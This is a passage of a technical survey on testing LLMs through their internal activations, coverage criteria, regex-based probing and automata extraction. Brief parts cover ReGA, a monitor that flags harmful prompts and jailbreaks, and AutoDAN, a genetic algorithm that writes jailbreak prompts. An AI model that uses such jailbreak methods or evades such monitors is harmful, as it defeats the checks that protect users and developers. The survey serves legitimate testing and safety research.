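Pr(y) × product over all tokens t of [sum over all s of Pr(s | y) × Pr(oₜ | s)]

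Each token contributes a separate factor, so shuffling the states in an answer would not change the verdict. Transitions still influence how the HMM groups the states during training, but the Markov chain version, which uses transitions directly in its verdict, does much worse.

LUNA's truth scores also don't depend on the order of the states, so A-B-D and D-B-A both score 0.39. Order can affect the score only when LUNA uses the option of combining a few consecutive steps into one state.

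Much of the HMM's lead may therefore come from using every token, while the classifiers it was compared with use only one. A fairer comparison would include a classifier that sees all the tokens without their order, which the main comparison in *PoLLMgraph* lacks. SAPLMA may also have had too little training data. All the methods learned from the same labelled answers, and TruthfulQA has far fewer questions than the 6,084 statements that Azaria and Mitchell used. On HaluEval, with 10,000 questions, the gap was less than half as large.

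It is also unclear why HMMs performed poorly in LUNA but well in PoLLMgraph. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results in LUNA to the HMM's extra layer of hidden states, but PoLLMgraph's best version has the same layer. The two projects turn hidden states into a verdict in different ways, which could matter more than the type of model.

PoLLMgraph's mistakes suggest that it partly detects unusual text. It flagged true answers about Napoleon's height and eating watermelon seeds, and Zhu and colleagues noticed that odd combinations of words tend to trigger false alarms. It accepted an answer claiming that scientists are hiding the existence of parallel universes. It did worse on kinds of question it hadn't seen in training, with a ROC AUC of around 0.7.

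Transitions look more useful for repair, where a program has to estimate what will happen next, although LUNA's state values already contain much of this information because they depend on how each answer turned out. In the three-answer example, B's value of 1/2 is also the chance of going from B to C instead of D, and A's value of 2/3 is the chance of never reaching D. The transitions also show which step to avoid. They might give better estimates when data are scarce, by combining steps from different answers, but neither project tested this.

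### What the activations reveal

All these methods assume that an LLM's activations differ between true and false statements. *PoLLMgraph* and SAPLMA provide some evidence for this, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes later evidence that even a linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations, can separate the two. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that the activations mainly reflect whether the LLM is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the statement is true.

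This would be a serious problem for semantics binding. An LLM that has often read that Sydney is the capital of Australia might recall this as easily as it recalls a fact. The answer would then pass through the same states as a true one, so a better way of grouping the states wouldn't help. The methods would still catch answers that the LLM makes up because it has nothing to recall.

Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) built a more recent tool, *ReGA*, which looks for harmful content rather than false statements. They criticise LUNA for needing hundreds to millions of states because it tries to model everything the LLM does. ReGA records only the middle layer while the LLM processes a mixture of safe and harmful text. The safe prompts include "What are the three primary colors?", and one of the harmful ones asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities.

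ReGA keeps the 8 to 64 directions in which these activations vary most. It then clusters the compressed activations, builds a Markov chain and gives each state and transition a safety score. It can check a prompt before the LLM answers and the whole conversation afterwards. Its average ROC AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations.

These figures are far better than LUNA's, but the task is probably easier. Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic and vocabulary, while a true and a false answer to the same question may differ by one word. The compression step ignores the labels, so it finds directions related to safety only if safety accounts for much of the variation in the examples. It could instead pick up some other difference between the two sets of text. Wei and colleagues report that ReGA also works against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an LLM into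 answering harmful requests. A developer can use ReGA's score to block a prompt or withhold an answer, but neither corrects the answer.

### The need for open weights

LUNA, PoLLMgraph, SAPLMA and ReGA all require access to an LLM's activations. People outside the company that developed the LLM have this access only if the company has published the weights. Song and colleagues note that many of the best LLMs are closed, and they chose their three LLMs partly because the weights were available and the models fitted on affordable hardware. Zhu and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since the companies that run LLMs are responsible for detecting false answers and have full access. That may be true for monitoring, but an outside tester who wants to check a company's claims about a closed LLM still can't use these methods.

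Such a tester could run the closed LLM's answers through an open LLM and record its activations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier works on statements given to an LLM as well as on those it generates. But the activations would reflect what the open LLM has learned, so errors that both LLMs share would be hard to find. The tester also couldn't use the resulting chain to find the states in which the closed LLM goes wrong, or to restart one of its answers from an earlier state.

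## Choosing test prompts by coverage of an LLM's internal states

LUNA's developers named test generation as a possible use of their abstract model but didn't try it. A year later, several of them took up the problem in *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024), which defines nine coverage criteria that measure how much of an LLM's internal behaviour a set of prompts exercises. LeCov measures coverage of individual parts of the network and doesn't group activations into states or count transitions.

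### Three kinds of coverage

Four of the criteria concern attention heads, the parts of an LLM that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. A head outputs a vector at every token, and LeCov reduces this vector to a single number, such as its mean or variance. It then divides the range of that number into k sections. For the mean,

mean attention coverage = (sections reached, added up over all heads) / (k × number of heads)

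Suppose an LLM has two heads and k is 10. If the prompts bring the first head's mean into three sections and the second head's into one, the coverage is 4/20, or 20%.

Another three criteria count neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. The simplest is

hyperactive neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds h at any token of any answer) / (all neurons)

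where h is a threshold. A stricter version counts a neuron only if it exceeds h at more than r tokens of the same answer. The third counts neurons that are at some point among the most active in their layer.

The last two criteria measure uncertainty. One uses the average probability of the output, and the other uses entropy, which is high when the LLM spreads its probability over many tokens:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible next tokens)

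entropy coverage = (sections of the entropy range reached) / k

If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7, "Sydney" 0.25 and a third token 0.05, the entropy is 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.22 = 1.08 bits. With sections half a bit wide, this token covers the third section.

Xie and colleagues first checked whether coverage rises with the variety of the prompts. They made 1,000 prompts by altering 100 TruthfulQA questions drawn from one, two, three or all of the dataset's categories. The table shows some results for LLaMA2-7B.

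| Criterion | One category | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention coverage | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Hyperactive neuron coverage | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Entropy coverage | 72.8% | 85.3% |

The scores do rise, but this doesn't show whether the prompts reveal faults. The scores are also hard for a tester to use. Hyperactive neuron coverage is almost complete, so new prompts can add little. Mean attention coverage is below 10%, and nobody knows how many of the uncovered sections any prompt could reach.

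### Ranking prompts and creating new ones

A tester who can judge only some of the answers can use LeCov to rank the prompts. LeCov calculates the coverage of each prompt separately and puts the prompts with the highest coverage first. The LLM still has to answer every prompt.

Xie and colleagues tried this on two LLMs from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Vicuna, selecting 5%, 10% or 15% of the prompts. The prompts came from three collections of factual questions (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open) and a set of texts that can lead an LLM to produce toxic text. The baselines were random selection and three methods that prioritize inputs for which the model's output is uncertain.

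The paper reports the results as errors, where lower is better, but doesn't define what the error is measured against. The target is probably a faulty answer, in which case a low error means most of the selected prompts made the LLM fail. For LLaMA2-7B on TruthfulQA, the criterion based on output probability had the lowest average error, 0.41, compared with 0.51 for the best baseline. On TriviaQA, the same criterion and LLM had an error of about 0.71, worse than random choice at about 0.61. A developer would therefore need a set of judged answers to choose among the nine criteria.

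Answer length might explain some of the gains. Every extra token gives a neuron another chance to exceed the threshold, so longer answers tend to have higher coverage. They also have more opportunities for mistakes. Ranking prompts by answer length would be a useful baseline, but the experiment didn't include it.

LeCov creates new prompts with a loop much like DeepCruiser's, in which coverage determines which prompts return to the queue. It alters prompts in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, inserting words, swapping two words, and adding punctuation.

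LeCov's criteria had an average success rate of 76% in making LLaMA2-7B fail across the four datasets, compared with 57% for the baselines. For Vicuna, the rates were 49% and 43%. Two of the three baselines were versions of AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm designed to write jailbreak prompts. The third is more informative because it uses LeCov's own loop but randomly chooses which prompts return to the queue. For LLaMA2-7B on NQ-open, this random version had a success rate of 60%, compared with 86% for hyperactive neuron coverage.

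That is a large gain from coverage alone, if the failures are real, but Xie and colleagues don't report checking whether the altered questions still made sense. Deleting one word from "What is the capital of Australia?" can leave "What is the capital of?", and a reply that names any city might count as a failure. Nonsense may also activate neurons that ordinary questions don't, so coverage guidance could favour broken questions. The judge for all three sets of factual questions was a model designed for TruthfulQA, and it may be less reliable on the other two.

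### Estimating accuracy from a few judged answers

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also uses activations to choose prompts, but does so to estimate how often an LLM is right without judging every answer.

1. Run every prompt through the LLM and record the middle layer just before the first token of the answer.
2. Compress these vectors with principal component analysis and divide them into clusters of equal size.
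3. Judge two answers from each cluster.
4. Choose the cluster to sample next.
5. From that cluster, choose the prompt that makes the LLM's confidence on the judged prompts most representative of the whole cluster. Judge the answer and return to step 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Average the judgements in each cluster, then weight each average by the cluster's share of the prompts.

Step 4 chooses the cluster with the highest value of

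B = (w / T) × (s + 2β / √T)

where w is the size of the cluster, T is the number of answers judged in it so far, s is the standard deviation of those judgements, and β is a constant. A cluster therefore gets more attention if its answers vary in quality or if few of them have been judged.

Suppose 1,000 prompts form two clusters of 500. The LLM always answers correctly in the first and half the time in the second, so its accuracy is 75%. AcTracer picks most of its test prompts from the second cluster, where s is about 0.5, compared with 0 in the first. The estimate is still about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 because each cluster's accuracy is weighted by the cluster's share of the 1,000 prompts.

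A tester looking for failures would judge only the second cluster. This would reveal more errors per judgement, but 50% of the sampled answers would be correct, which is a poor estimate of the LLM's accuracy. The two aims diverge even more if the LLM is always wrong in the second cluster. Then s is 0 there too, so there is no more reason for AcTracer to sample it than the first cluster, even though it is the best cluster for finding failures.

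Huang and colleagues tested AcTracer on five LLMs, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, with tasks covering general knowledge, mathematics, exams, truthfulness and code. They measured the relative error of the estimate as the share of judged answers rose from 5% to 50%, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of LLM and task. On Llama-3, its largest improvement over the best baseline was 37%, on NQ-open. The five baselines didn't include plain random sampling, the simplest method, so it's unclear how much a developer would gain over it.

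Fixing the number of clusters at eight raised the error by 33% to 128% on average, depending on the LLM. Using the last layer instead of the middle one raised it by about 22%.

AcTracer's error on truthfulness with Llama-2 was more than twice that of the best baseline. Huang and colleagues suggest that the main directions of variation in activations may not capture truthfulness in every LLM. LUNA compresses activations in the same way, so its truth values may be unreliable too.

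### The dispute over coverage

Researchers had debated coverage in image classifiers for years before LeCov. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. It presented neuron coverage as a better measure than code coverage of how thoroughly tests exercise a network.

One problem with neuron coverage is that the score depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured coverage for eight networks on ordinary images. The average was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly full coverage, and notes that networks can still have faults after reaching that level.

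Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising coverage helps to find faults. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial images and added a term that favours more even activation of neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, then correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 combinations. The correlation was strong and positive in only two of these, negative in 33 and undefined in eight.

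Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The correlation between coverage and naturalness was negative in 44 of 64 results and strongly positive in one.

Most of the correlations with faults were weak, which suggests that coverage is uninformative rather than harmful. The design also makes a trade-off likely, because the method optimizes for two goals at once. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded with no weight on coverage, and 35% succeeded at the highest weight. This is good evidence against adding coverage to an attack that already searches for errors directly, but weaker evidence about methods like LeCov's, which alter inputs at random and use coverage only to decide which to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

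Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended a study by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They used four image collections and DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that alters images, for example by rotating or blurring them. In one experiment, they took misclassified images that raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network each time. The network's quality didn't rise steadily with coverage.

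They also retrained networks on misclassified images that had not raised coverage. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of images on 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A larger experiment might find a difference, so this doesn't prove the images are equally useful.

Finally, Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with two methods that use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The gradient methods found significantly more failures (p < 0.001). But retraining on images from either approach didn't fix the failures found by the other, so a developer who used only the gradient methods would miss some weaknesses.

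Defenders of coverage have mostly responded with finer criteria. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, had already proposed concentrating on the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues argued that the earlier criteria fail because they cut continuous outputs at arbitrary thresholds and treat neurons as independent. Their alternative, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

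layer coverage = (sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons) / m²

and the total is the sum over the layers. Each neuron also pairs with itself, which adds its variance. In their experiments, Neural Coverage did better than earlier criteria both at rating test suites and at guiding the creation of new tests.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute much of this. They point out that adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger suite can't be worse at finding faults. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that don't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the inputs. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come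 first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues rated test suites. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score adversarial images above ordinary ones, because adversarial images reveal more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A single test that crashes a program reveals a fault even though it covers little, and a large suite can cover almost everything without revealing any faults. However, they accept that the experiment on guiding new tests was properly designed.

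*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises a further objection to fine criteria in general, arguing that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space, whereas natural inputs are sparse. The faults credited to high coverage may then come from the search for adversarial inputs instead.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two uses of coverage as one. Little evidence supports using a coverage score to decide whether a test suite is good. Using new coverage to decide which inputs to alter next has more support, at least compared with choosing at random, from DeepStellar's results on digits, Yuan and colleagues' experiment on guiding tests, and LeCov's comparison with its random version.

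LeCov's sections and thresholds avoid the problems with Neural Coverage, since extra prompts can't lower the score and prompt order doesn't affect it. But its experiments don't settle whether a higher score means a better set of prompts. A direct test would compare many prompt sets of the same size, with answers of similar length, to see whether those with higher coverage reveal a larger number of distinct failures.

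### From an unvisited state to a prompt

A coverage report can list the states that no prompt has reached, but it doesn't show which prompts would reach them, because an LLM computes activations from text and not the reverse. Some states may be unreachable by any prompt. If the activation space is divided into a fine grid, many cells contain no activations the LLM can produce, and a low coverage score doesn't distinguish these cells from real gaps in the tests.

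AcTracer records its vectors before the answer begins, so they depend only on the prompt. A state in the middle of an answer also depends on the tokens sampled so far, so the same prompt may reach it in one run and miss it in the next.

Altering known prompts, as LeCov does, is the simplest substitute for the missing function. It requires only a check of whether the new prompt has reached the target state. But changing a few words usually leaves the topic the same, so the method is better at exploring around known prompts than at finding a distant state.

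A tester could also have an LLM write candidates by showing it several prompts that reached states near the target and asking for more like them. Giving the LLM the target state's number wouldn't help, because the number has no meaning outside the abstract model. The results should be readable and more varied than altered prompts, though they may reflect the patterns the LLM tends to produce. New questions also come without known answers, so the replies may be harder to judge.

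Gradient search aims at the target directly. It measures the distance between the current activations and the target, then calculates how that distance would change with each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the network. It uses this to estimate the effect of replacing a token:

change in distance ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

Suppose the gradient is (1, −2) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). Replacing it with a token at (0, 1) should change the distance by (−1, 1) · (1, −2) = −3, while a token at (2, 1) should change it by −1. The first looks better, but the formula is accurate only for small changes, so the search has to run the LLM to check. A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give about 320,000 possible replacements. The search can rank them all with one gradient calculation, then run the LLM on only the most promising.

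This is probably the best method for reaching a particular state, but it requires the LLM's weights and tends to produce gibberish prompts. Penalizing improbable text makes the prompts more readable but the target state harder to reach.

A tester who has a large collection of real prompts may not have to write any. They could run the collection through the LLM, record the activations before each answer, and select prompts from clusters with few judged answers. These prompts would resemble what users type. But this method can't find a weakness that no prompt in the collection triggers.

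Any program that generates tests may produce invalid inputs. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five generators for image classifiers. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but some of these no longer had the label the generator assumed. The checks agreed with human assessors 78% of the time.

The problem may be worse for text, judging by the false alarms reported in the AEON paper. Coverage guidance could produce more false alarms, because a meaningless prompt can reach new states as easily as a useful one. A tester could reduce their number by checking each prompt before counting it towards coverage, though checks like AEON's still miss many of them.

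## Testing LLMs with finite automata

Unlike the arrows in LUNA's Markov chains, each arrow in a finite automaton is labelled with a character or token, so any path through the automaton spells out a string that a tester can use. The automaton can describe the strings the tester wants to ask about or the LLM's own behaviour. In the second case, a program has to learn the automaton by running the LLM.

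### Describing the questions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an LLM has learned George Washington's date of birth, February 22, 1732. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, point out problems with the two usual tests. In a multiple-choice test with four dates, the LLM may pick the right one by knowing only the year. If it instead completes "George Washington was born on" freely, it may write "this day in 1732" or "a farm", which are hard to grade. GPT-2 XL, an LLM from 2019, gave "this day in 1732" a higher probability than any date.

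Their tool, ReLM, covers every date at once. The tester writes a regular expression, which is a compact description of a set of strings. With \d for any digit, the pattern is

`George Washington was born on (January|February|...|December) \d{1,2}, \d{4}`

The bar means "or", and the numbers in braces give the number of digits allowed. The pattern allows 12 months, 110 one- or two-digit days and 10,000 years. That makes 13.2 million strings, including impossible dates such as January 99, 0000.

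ReLM turns the pattern into an automaton over characters. In the month, "J" leads to a state that allows "a" or "u", and "Ju" leads to one that allows "n" or "l". All twelve months end in the same state, so fewer than 100 states can represent all 13.2 million dates.

### One string, several tokenisations

GPT-2 works with tokens rather than characters, so ReLM has to convert the automaton from characters to tokens. This is hard because the same string can correspond to several token sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "The", "Th", "he" and the single letters, so the LLM can write the word "The" in four ways: The, Th-e, T-he and T-h-e. In general, a string of n characters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, though some of the pieces may not be in the vocabulary.

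The tokeniser always splits a given prompt in the same way, known as the canonical split, but the LLM can generate text with a different split. Kuchnik and colleagues found non-canonical splits in about 3% of random samples from the small version of GPT-2 and 2% of those from GPT-2 XL.

The probability that an LLM writes a given word is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split that word into tokens. If the four ways of splitting "The" had probabilities of 0.090, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the total would be 0.1, and a test that considered only the canonical split would miss a tenth of it.

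To include every way of splitting a string into tokens, ReLM finds each path in the character automaton that spells a token and adds an arrow, labelled with that token, from the path's start to its end. For example, the path T-h-e gets an arrow labelled "The". A tester can also set ReLM to keep only the canonical splits.

### Searching 13 million dates

ReLM then follows paths through the token automaton while the LLM supplies the probability of each next token. It can sample paths at random to estimate how often an output occurs, or search for the most probable string.

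For the search, ReLM gives each arrow a weight of −log p, where p is the token's probability. Adding weights is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most probable string. ReLM finds it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-planning method that always extends the unfinished path with the lowest total weight.

Suppose an LLM gives "May" a probability of 0.3 and "June" 0.2. The most likely day after "May" is 1, with probability 0.4, and the most likely day after "June" is 15, with probability 0.7. Choosing the most probable token at each step would produce May 1, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Dijkstra's algorithm also extends "May" first, but because 0.12 is lower than the 0.2 for "June", it then extends "June" and finds June 15, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. It never extends a month with a probability below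 0.14, because adding tokens can't raise a path's probability.

The tester can also exclude any token that isn't among the k most likely at its position. This removes every string that begins with the same prefix up to and including that token, so one step can eliminate thousands of dates.

In the real test, GPT-2 XL's most probable date was July 4, 1732, and the correct date was among its top ten. The LLM had therefore learned the year but not the day. ReLM can't determine which date is right, so the tester has to supply the correct date.

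### Memorisation, bias and toxic text

To test memorisation, Kuchnik and colleagues had GPT-2 XL generate web addresses and checked whether each led to a real page. About 27% of ReLM's attempts succeeded. Random generation reached 25% when allowed 64 tokens, but each attempt took 48 times as long. ReLM found valid addresses 15 times as fast as the best random method, partly because it never produces the same string twice. The check is rough because an address can exist without having been in the training data, and a memorised page may since have disappeared.

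The test for gender bias used the pattern "The (man|woman) was trained in", followed by one of ten fields such as art, medicine or math, with 5,000 samples for each gender. With canonical splits, GPT-2 XL linked women more with medicine, social sciences and art, and men more with computer science, information systems and engineering (p ≈ 10⁻²²⁹).

The result changed when the test allowed every split and let the LLM generate the opening words too. Art then dominated for both genders, and the p-value rose to about 10⁻¹⁸. A non-canonical split of "trained" was ten times as likely as the canonical one, and it led to words that begin like "art", such as "artificial". Returning to canonical splits but allowing one-character edits reversed the bias in art and business. Every version of the test found a difference between the genders, with a tiny p-value, but a tester who ran only one would have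 misjudged how stable the pattern is.

For toxic text, they searched part of The Pile, a large collection of training text, for six insults and found 2,807 matches. They gave GPT-2 XL the words before an insult and checked whether it could produce the insult using only its 40 most likely tokens at each step. With canonical splits and exact spelling, it could do so for 27% of the prompts. Allowing all splits and one-character edits raised this to 91% of the same prompts. The 2.5-fold improvement they report apparently compares the 91% with 37%, the exact method's rate on the full set of prompts.

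Some of the extra matches were false, such as "She's a witch", which is one letter away from an insult. The test also doesn't measure how often a user would see the insult. Three tokens with a probability of 1% each could all be among the top 40, yet the LLM would write them in a row only once in a million attempts.

The choice of pattern can affect a score as much as the choice of LLM. On 500 passages with the last word missing, GPT-2 XL's accuracy ranged from 41.6% to 71%, depending on which words the pattern allowed. The small version of GPT-2 reached 52.2% with the best pattern, higher than GPT-2 XL's accuracy with the worst.

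In *Replicating ReLM Results*, Adamson and Song (2025) reproduced key results from the ReLM paper. The original experiments all used GPT-2, though, and ReLM needs next-token probabilities, which users of commercial LLMs often can't see in full. Many current LLMs also work through a problem before they answer, so a pattern that forces them to give a date immediately could underestimate what they know.

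Developers use the same kind of automaton to keep an LLM's output in a fixed format, but ReLM's purpose is to measure the LLM.

### Learning an automaton from a network

A tester who doesn't know what to ask the network can have a program learn an automaton from it. The standard algorithm is L*, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one string and records whether it accepts the string. An equivalence query compares a proposed automaton with the network and returns a string that one accepts and the other rejects, if it finds one.

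The tester has to define what it means for an LLM to "accept" a string. It could mean that the LLM answers "yes", or that every token in the string is among the 40 most likely at its position.

Suppose a network should accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, which the network accepts, and then adds one symbol at a time. The network accepts 0 but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a new state. From there, the network rejects 10 and accepts 11. After these five queries, L* proposes an automaton with two states.

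| State | Verdict | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | accept | Even | Odd |
| Odd | reject | Odd | Even |

The equivalence query now tries longer strings. Suppose it finds that the network accepts 111, which the automaton rejects. The automaton treats 11 like the empty string, since both lead to Even. But adding a 1 to each gives 1, which the network rejects, and 111, which it accepts. So 11 needs its own state. L* adds it, runs more membership queries to fill in the new state's arrows, and proposes a new automaton.

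The string 111 is also a test. The network should have rejected it because it contains three 1s, so the tester has found a fault. In other cases, the network is right and only the automaton needs correcting. The tester needs to know the intended rule to tell these cases apart.

If the intended rule is also a finite automaton, the tester can compute the difference between it and the automaton learned from the network. Each accepting path in the difference gives a string that the network probably gets wrong. This is close to ordinary model-based testing, except that the tester has to run each string on the network to check that the error isn't in the learned automaton instead.

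### Finding disagreements

Nobody can compare a network with an automaton on every string, so the equivalence query has to be approximate. Testing random strings is the simplest option, but it rarely reveals a fault that occurs only in unusual strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples.

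Their program sorts these states into a few groups, which form a second automaton, and explores both automata together. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. If the network's classification differs from that of the L* automaton, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, so the program splits a group and compares the automata again.

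Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks to recognise balanced brackets with letters in between, such as "(a(b))". The networks correctly classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings. Within 400 seconds, the guided search produced automata that handled brackets nested up to 8 deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The automata from random search handled brackets nested only 2 or 3 deep and agreed on 87% and 94% of the strings. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted.

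Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random search found nothing new in 400 seconds.

After 178 seconds, the automaton for this network had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. The search can still produce useful tests when a network is too irregular for a small automaton to describe, because the strings are found during learning and each one is a confirmed difference, however poor the final automaton is.

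On simpler languages, the method was fast and mostly accurate. It recovered each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds, and it produced exactly the intended automaton for 36 of 54 randomly generated languages.

### Automata with probabilities

An LLM assigns probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, so a probabilistic automaton describes it better. Each state of this automaton has a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. Learning works much as in L*, but two strings share a state if the LLM gives similar probabilities after both of them, and after adding any allowed continuation to both.

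"Similar" needs a definition, because an LLM rarely gives exactly the same probability twice. One option is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treat probabilities in the same interval as equal. With 100 intervals, 0.312 and 0.318 would match.

In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024), Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues learned probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) from GPT-2 while a second automaton restricted the model's output. The restriction gives many symbols zero probability. Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, skips these symbols, which made it about 24 times as fast as the standard version on artificial automata with around 1,000 states.

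They repeated ReLM's question about men, women and fields of study, keeping only the two most likely symbols at each step. The table gives the learned probabilities for two tokeniser settings.

| | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

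"Medicine" is a single token with the space but splits into "med", "ic" and "ine" without it. Leaving out the space presumably also runs the words in the sentence together, so the setting with the space is probably the more realistic test. Engineering appears only for men with one setting and only for women with the other. Keeping only the top two fields exaggerates such contrasts, because a field that comes a close third is dropped.

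In another experiment, they had GPT-2 write decimal numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. They spent up to 30 seconds learning an automaton, then compared 10,000 of its numbers with 10,000 from GPT-2. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the distributions (p = 0.49 to 0.86). With this many samples, a large difference would have shown up, but a small one could remain.

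The match was worse when GPT-2 could use all 994 of its numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. After up to 300 seconds of learning, the automaton's numbers matched GPT-2's when sorted into ten bins (p = 0.76), but not when sorted into 20, where the p-value was extremely small. The automaton's first digits were roughly right, but the finer detail was not.

A learned automaton takes little time to use. Learning it and drawing 10,000 numbers took 308 seconds in total, compared with 400 seconds for Outlines, a tool that restricts the LLM directly.

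### A vocabulary of 20,000 words

Both experiments used few symbols. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with ordinary language. They extracted weighted automata, the type of machine that AbASG used for car trajectories, from recurrent networks that sorted news headlines into seven topics and comments into toxic and harmless.

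They clustered the networks' output probabilities into 40 states for headlines and 20 for comments. Each word has a table with the probability of moving from any state to any other. Suppose there are two states, Harmless and Toxic, and the automaton starts in Harmless. The word "idiot" moves it to Toxic with a probability of 0.9 and leaves it in Harmless with a probability of 0.1. If the network's average toxicity score is 0.95 in Toxic and 0.05 in Harmless, the automaton's toxicity score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

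Most words are rare, which makes their tables difficult to fill. The headlines contained 205,927 words in total, 20,317 of them distinct, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of the distinct words occurred no more than about twice. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its table, so the program has to guess the rest.

The next table compares several ways of guessing. Agreement is the share of test texts on which the automaton chose the same label as the network. Divergence measures how far apart their probabilities were, where 0 means they were identical.

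| Missing rows | Headlines: agreement | Divergence | Time | Comments: agreement | Divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled with zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 47 s | 57% | 0.09 | 167 s |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 56 s | 86% | 0.06 | 180 s |
| Based on similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 70 s | 91% | 0.02 | 200 s |
| Similar states, with additions | 84% | 0.12 | 85 s | 94% | 0.02 | 315 s |

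For the last row, the training data also includes extra sentences with synonyms, and the automaton has a fixed chance of staying in the same state so that earlier words affect its state for longer.

Agreement of 84% is impressive for an automaton with 40 states, but it is too low for finding faults. The headline network was wrong on 19% of the test set, and the automaton disagreed with it on 16%, so a tester who used the automaton to predict the network's errors could be misled almost as often as the network was wrong.

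### What the learner never asks

Weiss and colleagues' search needs the hidden states of a recurrent network. Transformers have no equivalent state, so programs that learn from them usually treat them as black boxes. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes one such method, in which Zhang and colleagues approximate a transformer's steps during generation and convert the result into a finite automaton.

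da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replaced the search through hidden states with random sampling and applied the method to a small transformer trained on balanced brackets. A finite automaton can follow brackets only to a fixed depth. They therefore learned a tree automaton, which also has finitely many states but reads the nested structure as a tree.

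The program accepts a proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random samples, where i is the number of the equivalence query. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query needs 74 samples. The chance of accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than 5% of such samples is then at most 5% over the whole run.

An earlier version of the method assumes that the network rejects every string with unmatched brackets, and so never tests one. With that assumption, the program needed only 136 queries to learn a two-state automaton that gave exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, so the transformer seemed to have learned its task perfectly.

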